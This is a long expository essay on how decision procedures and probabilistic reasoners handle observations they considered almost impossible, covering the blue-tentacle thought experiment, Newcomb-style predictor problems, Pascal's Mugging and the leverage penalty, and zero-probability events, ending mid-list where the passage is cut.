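# How a decision procedure should respond to observations it considers almost impossible

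## The problem and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it doesn't know everything relevant to the choice. In the usual treatment, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, revises them as it makes observations, and picks the action that then looks best. This works well for observations the agent half expected. But philosophers, statisticians, game theorists and economists have given quite different accounts of what the agent should do when it observes something it had considered almost impossible.

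Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay on probability and scientific reasoning, Yudkowsky (2005) asks readers how they would explain waking up one morning with a blue tentacle in place of their left arm. In this scenario, they can control the tentacle well enough to pick up a glass or drive a car.

The other case is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but holds a bomb that will kill whoever takes it. The boxes were set up by a predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the situation accordingly. She put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, and she errs once in a trillion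 trillion forecasts. An agent firmly disposed to take the left-hand box should therefore expect not to find a bomb in it, but the agent can see one there.

Discussions of such cases tend to conflate three questions: whether a rational agent must be able to explain the observation, whether it must have a sensible response to it, and what standard should be used to judge that response. A pilot whose speed indicators disagree can follow a checklist that keeps the aircraft flying long before anyone knows which instrument has failed, so she has a sensible response without an explanation. In Bomb, the predictor wrote in a note that she had forecast the right-hand box, which explains why the bomb is there. People still disagree about which box to take because they judge the choice by different standards.

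The easiest question to overlook is what makes a decision rule good. MacAskill distinguishes the criterion for judging success from the method an agent uses to achieve it. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly. She will do better with rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. Similarly, an agent could respond to an observation it considers almost impossible by following a rule it never questions, but we would still have to work out what makes that rule a good one.

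### Beliefs, choices and policies

Suppose a householder owns a boiler with a warning lamp. Before looking at the lamp, she assigns probabilities to four possibilities: the boiler is faulty and the lamp is lit (4%), it is faulty and the lamp is dark (1%), it is sound and the lamp is lit (6%), and it is sound and the lamp is dark (89%). These probabilities, held before the observation, are her prior. She then looks and sees that the lamp is lit.

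Conditioning is the standard rule for revising a prior, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two steps. The agent first assigns zero probability to every possibility that the observation rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Here the observation rules out the two "dark" possibilities, leaving 4% and 6%, and multiplying both by ten gives 40% and 60%. Her posterior, the probability she now holds that the boiler is faulty, is 40%. In symbols, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40.

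To choose, she needs each act's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here dollars stand for utility. An engineer's visit costs $100 and prevents any damage, while a faulty boiler left alone does $1,000 of damage. When the lamp is lit, leaving the boiler alone has an expected cost of 0.4 × $1,000 = $400, so she should call the engineer. When the lamp is dark, the chance of a fault is only 1 in 90, so leaving the boiler alone has an expected cost of about $11, and she should do that.

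A decision procedure, as the term will be used from here on, is a rule that takes an observation as input and gives an action as output. A policy is the full list of a procedure's responses, one for every observation it could receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of possible outputs. The householder has two possible observations and two actions, which makes four policies:

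| Policy | Expected cost before she looks |
|---|---|
| Call if lit, ignore if dark | $20 |
| Never call | $50 |
| Always call | $100 |
| Ignore if lit, call if dark | $130 |

The list includes entries for observations that never come, and freezing counts as a response. So in one sense every procedure has a response to every observation. The issue is whether that response is good and whether choosing it in advance was worth the effort.

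### Kinds of improbability

Some observations are improbable only because they are specific. Anyone who flips a fair coin twenty times gets one particular sequence out of 2^20 = 1,048,576, which had a probability of about one in a million. This is no cause for concern and needs no further explanation, because every other sequence was just as unlikely and, as Yudkowsky notes, no model predicts a fair coin better than even odds do. He imagines a numerologist who finds it obvious why 7 won last week's lottery, out of 52 possible numbers, but who will not give any number a better chance than 1 in 52 next week.

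A fair coin produces twenty heads in a row exactly as often as any other sequence of twenty flips, but a two-headed coin produces them every time. Someone who initially gave the coin a one in ten thousand chance of having two heads should, after conditioning on twenty heads, be about 99% confident that it does. How strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another depends on how much more probable it is under the first than under the second.

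Now suppose that the coin goes up and does not come down. Neither hypothesis allows for that. The tentacle is similarly improbable under every hypothesis that the agent takes seriously. It remains improbable even when described more loosely, since "some limb that is not an arm" is hardly more likely than "a blue tentacle". A jumbled sequence of flips is different because it belongs to the huge class of jumbled sequences, one of which was nearly certain to turn up.

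Conditioning still yields an answer here, provided the probabilities are above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how very surprising evidence eliminates most of the agent's credence, and the small remainder is then scaled up dramatically to make up the loss. The answer therefore depends on ratios between tiny probabilities that the agent had no reason to set carefully. Few people, for example, have a view on whether a lifelong hallucination is ten times more likely than a surgical prank or ten times less likely. The agent may also lack the right hypothesis altogether. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that such an agent is smaller than its world and so cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

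A probability is negligible if it is so small that the agent ignores it in ordinary planning, but still above zero. Yudkowsky calls the probability of a magical origin for the tentacle "effectively zero", but in the same essay he forbids assigning an actual zero. He scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. In base ten, a forecaster loses 2 points for having given the actual outcome a probability of 1%, 24 points for one in a trillion trillion, and infinitely many for zero.

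The difference between a tiny probability and zero also matters for learning. Someone who gives the two-headed coin one chance in a trillion trillion will reach even odds after about eighty heads in a row. If she gives it zero, no run of heads will raise that probability, because zero times any factor is zero. And when the observation itself had probability zero (a null event), Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, so the agent needs some other rule.

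### Why planning for rare events looks pointless

A policy's expected utility is ordinarily a sum over observations, where each term is the probability of an observation times the expected utility of the policy's response given that observation. Changing the response to one observation changes only that observation's term. So if an observation has probability p, choosing a better response to it can raise the policy's expected utility by at most p times the stake, which is the difference in expected utility between the best and worst responses to that observation.

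For the lit lamp, p is 0.1 and the stake is $300, since ignoring it costs $400 and calling costs $100. The product is $30, which is the gap in the table between calling when the lamp is lit and never calling. If the lamp lit up once in a million times, with the same stake, the right response would be worth three hundredths of a cent, less than the cost of a minute's thought. One-in-a-million events are also so numerous that an agent that prepared for each separately would do little else. At most it might adopt a general precaution for the whole class, since *some* rare event may be fairly likely even when each one is not.

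The argument can fail in two ways. First, the stakes can be enormous. If a trillion dollars depends on the response to a one-in-a-million event, getting that response right is worth up to a million dollars in expected value. If stakes can grow without limit, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore on these grounds alone.

The other failure occurs when the response to one observation affects what happens in other cases, as it can if somebody predicts the response. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example called Counterfactual Mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average.

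If the coin is instead loaded so that heads comes up once in a million tosses, the bound implies that the response to Omega's request should matter by no more than a hundredth of a cent. But a policy of paying is worth about $9,999.99, nearly all of it from cases in which Omega never makes the request. The rarer the request, the more the response to it is worth. A response can also change how often an observation occurs. In Bomb, if an agent is firmly disposed to take the left-hand box, the predictor will almost certainly leave that box empty.

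### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

Theories of choice differ on whether an agent may count effects of this kind in favour of a response. The standard example of this disagreement is a simpler puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has since left.

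An agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box holds. But if the predictor remains as accurate as she has been, agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent compares acts by their effects, holding fixed whatever the acts cannot influence. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent takes both boxes.

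An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) prefers the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed, which she works out using ordinary conditional probabilities. Leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so she takes only that box.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), which says an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, both her act and the predictor's forecast depend on this output, so she takes only the opaque box.

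In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy that is best according to her prior, without first updating on what she observes. In Newcomb's problem, she takes only the opaque box, because the predictor fills it if that is her policy.

### Judging before and after the observation

A response can be judged ex ante, before the observation and over all the cases that might arise, or ex post, after the observation and only for the case that has arisen. The two judgements agree for the householder. The best of her four policies includes calling the engineer if the lamp is lit, and once it is lit, calling is still the better act. The judgements agree because her expected utility is a sum of separate terms, so making each term as large as possible gives the largest total.

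An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it carries out the plan that looked best beforehand. People often fail at this because their preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, as each opportunity to save approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. In Counterfactual Mugging, only the agent's information changes. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the reference wiki of an online forum on rationality, agents who follow CDT or EDT will refuse to pay Omega when the request comes, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. Once the agent has seen heads and conditioned on it, tails has probability zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its expected payoff.

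Philosophers disagree about whether that refusal is a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a middle position that some defenders of CDT take on Newcomb's problem. They hold that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational. This position accepts the ex ante verdict on dispositions and the ex post verdict on acts. I think it is coherent, though it gives a rational person good reason to make herself act irrationally.

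When the response to a rare observation has no effect elsewhere, ex ante and ex post evaluation never rank acts in opposite orders, but the difference in value between the acts is much smaller ex ante. If the lamp lights up once in a million times, ignoring it is a $300 mistake ex post but only a 0.03-cent mistake ex ante. If the probability is exactly zero, the ex ante difference vanishes, so a policy can be optimal under the agent's prior and still prescribe a disastrous act for that observation.

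## Whether an absurd observation must be explained

Near the end of *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky leaves readers blank space to come up with an explanation of the blue tentacle, then offers none himself, on the grounds that the event isn't going to happen. Much of the essay up to that point supports this response, though it can look like a refusal to take part in the thought experiment. The support starts with the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than one.

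### Why a theory that fits everything explains nothing

Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster must divide among the possible outcomes. If a lamp can flash red, blue or green, she can put more clay on blue only by taking it from red or green, so she cannot give red a 75% chance and blue an 80% chance.

Suppose an experimenter pays her according to the share she put on the colour that flashes. Red flashes six times in ten, and blue and green twice each. If she divides a dollar among the colours and gets back whatever she put on the right one, an honest division of 60-20-20 earns her 44 cents a round on average, while putting the whole dollar on red earns 60 cents. This scheme rewards exaggeration, whereas under a proper scoring rule she does best on average by stating exactly the probabilities she holds.

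More than one rule has this property, so Yudkowsky adds a second requirement. Two forecasts in a row should earn the same total whether the experimenter scores them separately or as one forecast of the pair. Suppose the forecaster gives green 60% on the first flash and, after seeing green, gives blue 25% on the second. Her probability for green followed by blue is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, so the score for 15% must equal the score for 60% plus the score for 25%. The logarithm is the function that turns products into sums in this way. In base ten, the two forecasts score −0.22 and −0.60, and the pair scores −0.82.

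This score penalizes a forecaster for spreading her probability widely. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment that can yield any whole number from 0 to 99 and yields 51. A precise theory assigned 51 a 90% chance. A vague theory assigned a 90% chance to the fifties as a whole, or 9% to each of the ten numbers. The hypothesis of complete ignorance assigned every number a 1% chance. All three are compatible with the result, and the first two both count as successful 90% predictions. Yet the precise theory gains on the vague one by a factor of ten, because 51 was ten times as probable under it. Yudkowsky starts the precise theory, the vague theory and complete ignorance at odds of 1 : 10 : 200. One result of 51 brings them to 90 : 90 : 200, and a second brings them to 810 : 81 : 20, which gives the precise theory a probability of 89%.

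People who explain an event afterwards usually ask only whether a story fits it, but one story can fit every possible outcome. Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. The laws of probability forbid this. If fear is evidence of guilt, calm must be evidence of innocence, though it may be weaker evidence.

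Common explanations of the tentacle, such as a god, aliens or a lifelong dream in a hospital bed, would fit many other absurdities just as well. Yudkowsky asks why aliens would do that particular thing, out of the billion things they might do, and why on that morning after so many ordinary ones. In his sense, a theory explains the tentacle only if it concentrates significant probability on that outcome and the case for it would have been convincing in advance.

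His test is whether someone who heard the explanation the night before the event would go to bed worried. He imagines a medical researcher who notices that her new theory of anatomy implies a small chance of arms turning into tentacles, laughs, and feels slightly nervous. If it then happened, she would have a good explanation. By the same test, someone who proposes witchcraft but sleeps soundly has not explained the event.

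Philosophers of science were arguing about a similar requirement long before. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, says that scientists who deduce an event from laws and particular circumstances explain it by showing that it was to be expected. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, asks more generally whether an explanation must make probable what it explains. Hempel had answered yes, and the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon had answered no. Mellor sides with Hempel but accepts most of Jeffrey and Salmon's criticisms.

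They ask how probable the event is once we grant the explanation. Yudkowsky also wants the explanation to be probable enough beforehand that the agent anticipates the event. His slogan is that to explain is to anticipate. This is hard to reconcile with Mellor, who insists on objective probabilities, such as a fair coin's disposition to land tails half the time. Mellor points out that what people expect of a coin does not explain how it lands.

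### The most probable explanation after the event

In the comments on the essay, readers raised an objection that relies only on Bayes' rule. Someone who has woken up with a tentacle wants to know which hypothesis is most probable given the tentacle. Conditioning on the tentacle, T, divides every hypothesis's joint probability with T by the same number, P(T). So the most probable hypothesis H is the one with the largest joint probability, P(T given H) × P(H). These products may all be tiny, but one can still be much larger than the rest.

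This calculation compares three hypotheses, using guessed numbers for illustration. Suppose a vivid and lasting hallucination has a one-in-a-million chance of beginning on any given night, and one such hallucination in a hundred million is of a blue tentacle in place of the left arm. Secret surgery by people far ahead of published medicine is much less likely to happen, but such surgeons might well attach something strange. The third hypothesis is that a powerful unknown agent, such as an alien or a god, decides to interfere that night and has a billion things to choose from.

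| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the tentacle if true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 10^−6 | 10^−8 | 10^−14 | 98.9% |
| Secret surgery | 10^−14 | 10^−2 | 10^−16 | 1.0% |
| Unknown agent | 10^−8 | 10^−9 | 10^−17 | 0.1% |

The products add up to about one in a hundred trillion, so someone with these beliefs has no reason to worry about waking up with a tentacle. If she seems to wake up with one, she should still be about 99% confident that she is hallucinating, provided these three hypotheses are the only ones.

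The posteriors depend only on the ratios between the products. If all three priors were a million times smaller, she would get the same posteriors. If only one guess changes, the posteriors can be very different.

| Change to the guesses | Hallucination | Secret surgery | Unknown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| All three priors a million times lower | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
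| Prior for surgery 1,000 times higher | 9.1% | 90.9% | under 0.1% |
| Prior for an unknown agent 1,000 times higher | 49.8% | 0.5% | 49.8% |
| Tentacle 1,000 times rarer among hallucinations | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |

A factor of a thousand is a modest error for guesses like these. So although the objectors are right that the question has an answer, an agent who calculates it from whatever tail probabilities she happens to have may become very confident in the wrong hypothesis.

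Further observations can help. Suppose she asks a neighbour whether he can see the tentacle, and he says yes. She was nearly certain to hear that reply if surgeons or an unknown agent put the tentacle there, but had, say, a one in ten chance of hearing it if she is hallucinating. Her confidence in the hallucination falls from 98.9% to 90.1%, and her confidence in surgery rises to 9%. The same reply from a second neighbour would change her confidence less, since a hallucination that includes one such reply could easily include another.

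Yudkowsky's own arithmetic also counts against one of his complaints. He says that gods, aliens and dreams amount to hypotheses of complete ignorance because they fit every outcome equally. But in the same essay, he adds a "stupid" theory to the number experiment that gives a 90% chance of a result below 10. Under this theory, 51 has a probability of about 0.1%, a tenth of its probability under complete ignorance. A single 51 therefore raises the odds of ignorance against the stupid theory from 20:1 to 200:1. On the morning of the tentacle, the ordinary view that arms stay arms is in the same position as the stupid theory. It assigned almost all of its probability to other outcomes, so a hypothesis that predicts nothing in particular can become more probable than it.

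This doesn't happen with every unlikely observation. Yudkowsky considers someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin is fixed to produce some particular sequence of ten flips, and who then sees a jumbled sequence. Her 1% was spread over all 1,024 possible sequences, so a fair coin was as likely as a fixed one to produce the sequence she saw, and she should still think there is a 1% chance that the coin is fixed. She has learned only which sequence it would be fixed to produce. The tentacle is different because, although meddling aliens may be very unlikely to choose a tentacle, ordinary biology is even less likely to produce one overnight.

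### What survives of the refusal

Yudkowsky's argument holds up as a warning about what to believe in advance. The probability of the tentacle is the sum of its joint probabilities with every hypothesis, so it can't be smaller than any one of them. Someone who claims that her view of the world makes the tentacle fairly likely is committed to expecting it. If she was not at all worried the night before, she did not hold that view then, even if she claims it the next morning.

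He also says that because the probability he gives to a magical explanation is effectively zero, that explanation would not help him even if he did wake up with a tentacle. This doesn't follow unless the probability is exactly zero. Nobody would have worried beforehand that the coin with a slight chance of being two-headed would land heads twenty times in a row, but once it has, it is almost certainly two-headed.

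One passage in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* even relies on the comparison that the objectors recommend. Yudkowsky imagines two million beings on different planets. For half of them, some hypothesis has a prior of one in a thousand and gives a one in a hundred chance of a tentacle. For the other half, the figures are one in a hundred and one in ten. If they are all well calibrated, meaning that things they give a probability of 1% happen 1% of the time, about ten of the first group and a thousand of the second will end up with tentacles for those reasons. He infers that anyone who finds a tentacle should suspect the sort of explanation she would have called more probable beforehand. He is comparing joint probabilities, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. With enough beings, the comparison would give the same result if both were a trillion times smaller.

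In probability theory, it also doesn't matter that she thinks of an explanation only after the event, as Yudkowsky himself says. Scientists accepted Newton's theory of gravitation mainly because it accounted precisely for orbits and tides that astronomers had already recorded. The discovery of Neptune confirmed a striking advance prediction only much later, in 1846. Yudkowsky calls the demand for advance predictions a morality of science that protects people from a mistake they find hard to avoid.

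The mistake is to overestimate P(T given H) once T has happened. Someone looking at a blue tentacle will find it easy to imagine that aliens would want to give her one. In the table, changing the corresponding figure for hallucination by a factor of a thousand turned a near certainty into an 8% possibility. Yudkowsky's warning therefore also applies after the event, when the agent estimating likelihoods already knows what happened. A useful check is to ask what each hypothesis predicts for the next day before that day arrives.

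He suggests that most of the available stories would fail this check. If aliens did it, he asks, what will they do tomorrow? If they could do anything, he sees no reason to care whether it was aliens or a hallucination. But the agent does have a reason to care, because she has to decide what to do, and she can decide without being able to predict what will happen to her other arm. If she is probably hallucinating, she should not drive a car, even if the tentacle works well. She should ask for a doctor, and if surgery begins to look more likely, she should also call the police.

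The best part of Yudkowsky's refusal may be that he insists on staying bewildered. He expects that if he did wake up with a tentacle, the cause would be something perfectly normal that he had failed to foresee, and he can't say what. The calculation above has no row for such a cause. Suppose the agent had reserved a 1% prior probability for being badly wrong about the world in some way she could not describe. To calculate its posterior, she would need the probability of a blue tentacle given that error. If she guesses one in a trillion, the product is 10^−14, the same as for hallucination, whose posterior falls from 98.9% to about 50%. If she guesses one in a million, the unknown error gets almost all of the posterior probability. She has no good way to choose between these guesses, so she should treat the 98.9% as a comparison among the explanations she has thought of.

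### Counting the evidence in bits

All of this assumes that experience can raise a hypothesis from a tiny prior to a substantial posterior. Whether it can depends on how tiny the prior is. A bit of evidence is an observation that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each bit doubles the odds, so a hypothesis with a prior of 2^−k needs about k bits to reach even odds. Each head is one bit in favour of the two-headed coin, which is why a prior of one in a trillion trillion needed about eighty heads.

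Twenty bits of evidence overcome a prior of about one in a million. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that this is less demanding than it sounds, since anyone who watches twenty coin flips receives that much evidence for the sequence she sees. Overcoming the prior of 10^−14 for secret surgery takes 47 bits.

Evidence may also accumulate slowly. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses such a case in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of his chapter "Queer uses for probability theory". A woman guesses correctly 25.36% of the time, where chance alone would give 20%. Each trial provides, on average, only about 0.012 bits of evidence that she can guess at that rate rather than at chance, so a hundred bits would take about 8,200 trials. An experimenter who ran enough trials could overcome almost any prior that a person would write down.

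But the bits have to favour the hypothesis over each of its rivals. Jaynes notes that the results look fantastically improbable by chance, and that one should then ask whether they are also fantastically improbable if Mrs Stewart is telepathic. The readers wanted the same comparison for the tentacle. Chance is not the only alternative, however. Cheating could make the same success rate just as likely as telepathy would, in which case no number of trials would change the ratio of their probabilities. Jaynes concludes that no experiment of this kind could convince him of telepathy, because he finds several forms of deception or error more plausible from the start. Better results would only make him more confident of those. He doesn't give telepathy a probability of zero, and an experiment with safeguards that rule out cheating might change his mind.

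### The agent whom no evidence could persuade

*Pascal's Muggle* concerns a prior so small that no kind of experiment could overcome it. It builds on Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In the puzzle, a shabbily dressed stranger claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a computer simulation. He offers to use his powers to save a googolplex of lives in exchange for five dollars. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

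Under a complexity prior, the usual way of making improbability precise, the stranger's story is not improbable enough to offset the size of the promise. This prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every bit in its shortest complete description, written in a formal language such as a computer program. Yudkowsky notes that Thor is a simple explanation of lightning in English, but that a program simulating Thor's mind would be much longer than one simulating the equations of electromagnetism. If the stranger had promised only a googol of lives, the penalty might have been enough, since a description of 332 bits brings the prior down to 10^−100. But writing "googolplex" instead of "googol" takes very few extra bits, and the size of a promise can grow vastly faster than the length of its description. The expected value of paying five dollars is then enormous, and for an agent who considers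 ever larger promises, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge to a finite value.

A leverage penalty is meant to deal with this by reducing the prior of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. In the alley, the agent gives the stranger's offer a prior of about one in a googolplex and keeps her five dollars.

The stranger then tears open the sky, blue fire surrounds the gap, and people in the next street scream. The agent now accepts that he may well be a Matrix Lord, but she still can't believe that a googolplex of lives depends on her. To raise that claim to even odds, she would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky supposes that a brain takes in about a megabit of sensory input a second, and that each of those bits has at least one chance in a trillion of being an error. Each bit of input can therefore favour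 a hypothesis by at most a trillion to one, which is about 40 bits of evidence, and a century of experience could supply at most about 10^17 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky's own ceiling is much higher, a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), but it is still far too low. However impressive the display, it will always be more probable that her neurons rearranged themselves by chance to produce the same experience.

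A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly match petabytes of telescope data. The agent works out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, whose existence would depend on what humans do now. The prior that protected her from a swindler in the alley now makes her reject the equations, despite the evidence, because of what somebody might later do with them.

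*Pascal's Muggle* also gives the economist Robin Hanson's justification for the leverage penalty. On this view, the penalty reflects how few people in any population can be in a position to decide everyone's fate. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for a decision, and that a person's fate can depend on at most ten such decisions. Then the chance that a randomly chosen agent is responsible for the fate of X people is at most 100/X. An agent that applies the penalty need not doubt every large claim. Yudkowsky applies it to the hundred billion humans who have lived so far, assuming that they may decide the fate of some 10^80 future centuries of life. The prior is around 10^−68, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. If we take the universe at face value, looking around a room provides that much evidence, because hardly any of those other lives would contain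 such an experience.

| Claim | Prior | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Secret surgery, in the calculation above | 10^−14 | 47 |
| A particular sequence of 100 coin flips | 2^−100 | 100 |
| Being an early human with 10^80 centuries of life at stake | 10^−68 | 226 |
| Being able to save a googolplex of lives | 1 / googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

Yudkowsky says he noticed a further consequence of Hanson's version only later. Let N be the number of lives on offer and 1/N the prior. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The posterior rises to a billion divided by N, and multiplying by N gives an expected benefit of a billion lives. So the agent should hand over the five dollars, even though she remains almost certain that the stranger is lying. The expected benefit grows in exact proportion to the strength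 of the evidence. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever. He says that if he saw a hole in the sky, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a prior.

### A minimum weight for every hypothesis

A complexity prior with no leverage penalty would never leave an agent in this position. Under such a prior, every hypothesis she can describe has a minimum probability that depends only on the length of its description. If a formal description fills a thousand characters at eight bits each, the prior is at least 2^−8,000, or about 10^−2,408. This is far smaller than any probability in the tentacle case, but she could still gather 8,000 bits of evidence, which would take about 656,000 trials at Mrs Stewart's rate. An agent who has time to read a hypothesis usually has time to receive enough evidence for it, provided some experiment can distinguish it from competing hypotheses.

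An agent with this prior has no defence against the stranger's first offer, made before he has shown her any evidence, so Yudkowsky proposes combining the two penalties. The leverage penalty cancels the size of the promise, so a hypothesis with a k-bit description contributes at most about 2^−k lives to the expected benefit, and these contributions have a finite sum. Yudkowsky uses a joke to show that the leverage penalty alone is not enough. If the prior is exactly 1/N, an offer to save N lives for five dollars is worth one life in expectation. But an offer to save N/500 lives for a penny is also worth one life, so the agent can haggle the stranger down to that and pay the penny.

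The combined prior does not guarantee a hypothesis a minimum weight based on its length alone. The claim about a googolplex of lives is short, but its probability is too low for any evidence to matter. Yudkowsky offered the proposal as his best current idea and expected somebody to find holes in it. He first called the problem "semi-open", then changed that to "wide-open".

Some philosophers and forum writers are willing to accept extreme confidence. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends being extremely sure that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and certain of it if he claims he can do infinite harm. Its author thinks this is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. The author admits that it may not always work, because an agent whose probabilities shrink as the stakes rise can still end up taking some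 long shots, and she may find evidence for a claim that her prior heavily penalised.

Several readers of *Pascal's Muggle* argued that an agent's probabilities should reflect what the world is like and should not be penalized because her utilities have grown too large. They would put an upper limit on utility instead. If no outcome can be worth more to her than saving a trillion lives is worth now, a promise with a probability of 10^−30 is worth at most 10^−18 of a life, whatever number the stranger names. She can then keep a prior under which evidence could persuade her of anything she can describe, so she would not have to reject her colleague's equations. The drawback is that beyond some point she would hardly care whether more lives were saved, which many people who think about large stakes find unacceptable.

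## Beliefs about events of probability zero

All the calculations about the tentacle used a prior probability above zero. If an agent assigns it exactly zero, Bayes' rule fails, and comparing hypotheses no longer helps, because each has zero joint probability with the tentacle.

Careful agents can't always avoid assigning probability zero to events that could happen. Suppose an infinitely fine dart is thrown at a line from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely to be hit. If each point had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than one. So each point has probability zero, yet the dart must land on one of them. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, asks how likely it is that the dart landed on 1/4, given that it landed on either 1/4 or 3/4. The answer is surely one half, but the ratio formula gives 0/0.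 He concludes that the formula constrains conditional probabilities where it applies, but can't be what we mean by them.

Probability zero also arises in more ordinary ways. A simple model of a die has six outcomes and leaves out landing on an edge. Someone who conditions on having rolled an odd number assigns every even number probability zero from then on.

### Why expected utility permits a ruinous response

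The statistician Leonard Savage defined an event as null for an agent if she is indifferent between any two acts that have the same consequences outside it. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, the null events are exactly those with probability zero.

Suppose a woman gives zero probability to waking up with a tentacle. Under one plan, she calls an ambulance if it happens, and under another she cuts the tentacle off with a kitchen knife. Both plans have the same expected utility, so expected utility theory permits either. It also permits her to turn down free insurance that would pay her a million dollars if the tentacle appeared. If the tentacle does appear, she can't calculate an expected utility, because she has no posterior.

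Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace both problems to the same fault. Turning down the insurance violates admissibility, which rules out any act that does worse than an alternative in some state and better in none. She also has no basis for choosing once the event has happened, because she has no posterior.

### Giving every possibility some probability

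The most direct fix is regularity, which requires an agent to assign probability zero only to what is impossible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended versions of it. With a finite number of states, regularity solves both problems. The woman takes the free insurance, because it now has a positive expected value, and she can condition on anything that might happen.

Hájek objects that regularity conflicts with conditioning. After someone conditions on an odd roll, she gives "even" probability zero, so her probabilities are no longer regular. He adds that, under regularity, an omniscient being would count as irrational for being certain which world is actual. A defender can reply that no observation deserves complete certainty. Richard Jeffrey devised a form of updating for uncertain observations, in which an observation shifts the probabilities of several possibilities without taking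 any to zero or one. The reply works well for the tentacle example, since the woman has good reason to doubt her eyes.

Real-valued probabilities can't give every point on a line that a dart might hit a positive probability. At most ten mutually exclusive events can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on. So we can list all the events in a mutually exclusive set that have positive real probabilities, but no list can include every point on a line. Lewis and Skyrms therefore allowed infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If each point has the infinitesimal probability ε, and we learn that the dart hit one of two points, the ratio formula gives each a probability of ε/2ε, or one half, as it should.

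Timothy Williamson argued that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss from the second onwards does. A happens only if the first toss lands heads and B happens, so A is half as probable as B. But B is also an endless run of heads and differs from A only in starting a second later, so the two should be equally probable. A probability equal to half of itself must be zero, even if infinitesimal values are allowed.

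Some defenders of infinitesimals deny that A and B should be equally probable, since B can happen without A. Their critics answer that starting one second earlier or later makes no physical difference to how likely a run of heads is. Keeping regularity here means giving up a very natural symmetry, which is a serious drawback in a theory of chance. But a person with a few hypotheses about her arm can be regular without giving up such a symmetry. She is more likely to have trouble because she never thought of the right hypothesis and so gave it no probability at all.

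### Taking conditional probability as basic

Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi started from conditional probabilities instead of deriving them from unconditional ones. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, state a version for a finite number of states that goes back to Rényi. The agent has a probability distribution for every non-empty event E, including events that she expects never to occur, and these distributions satisfy two conditions:

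- P(E given E) = 1.
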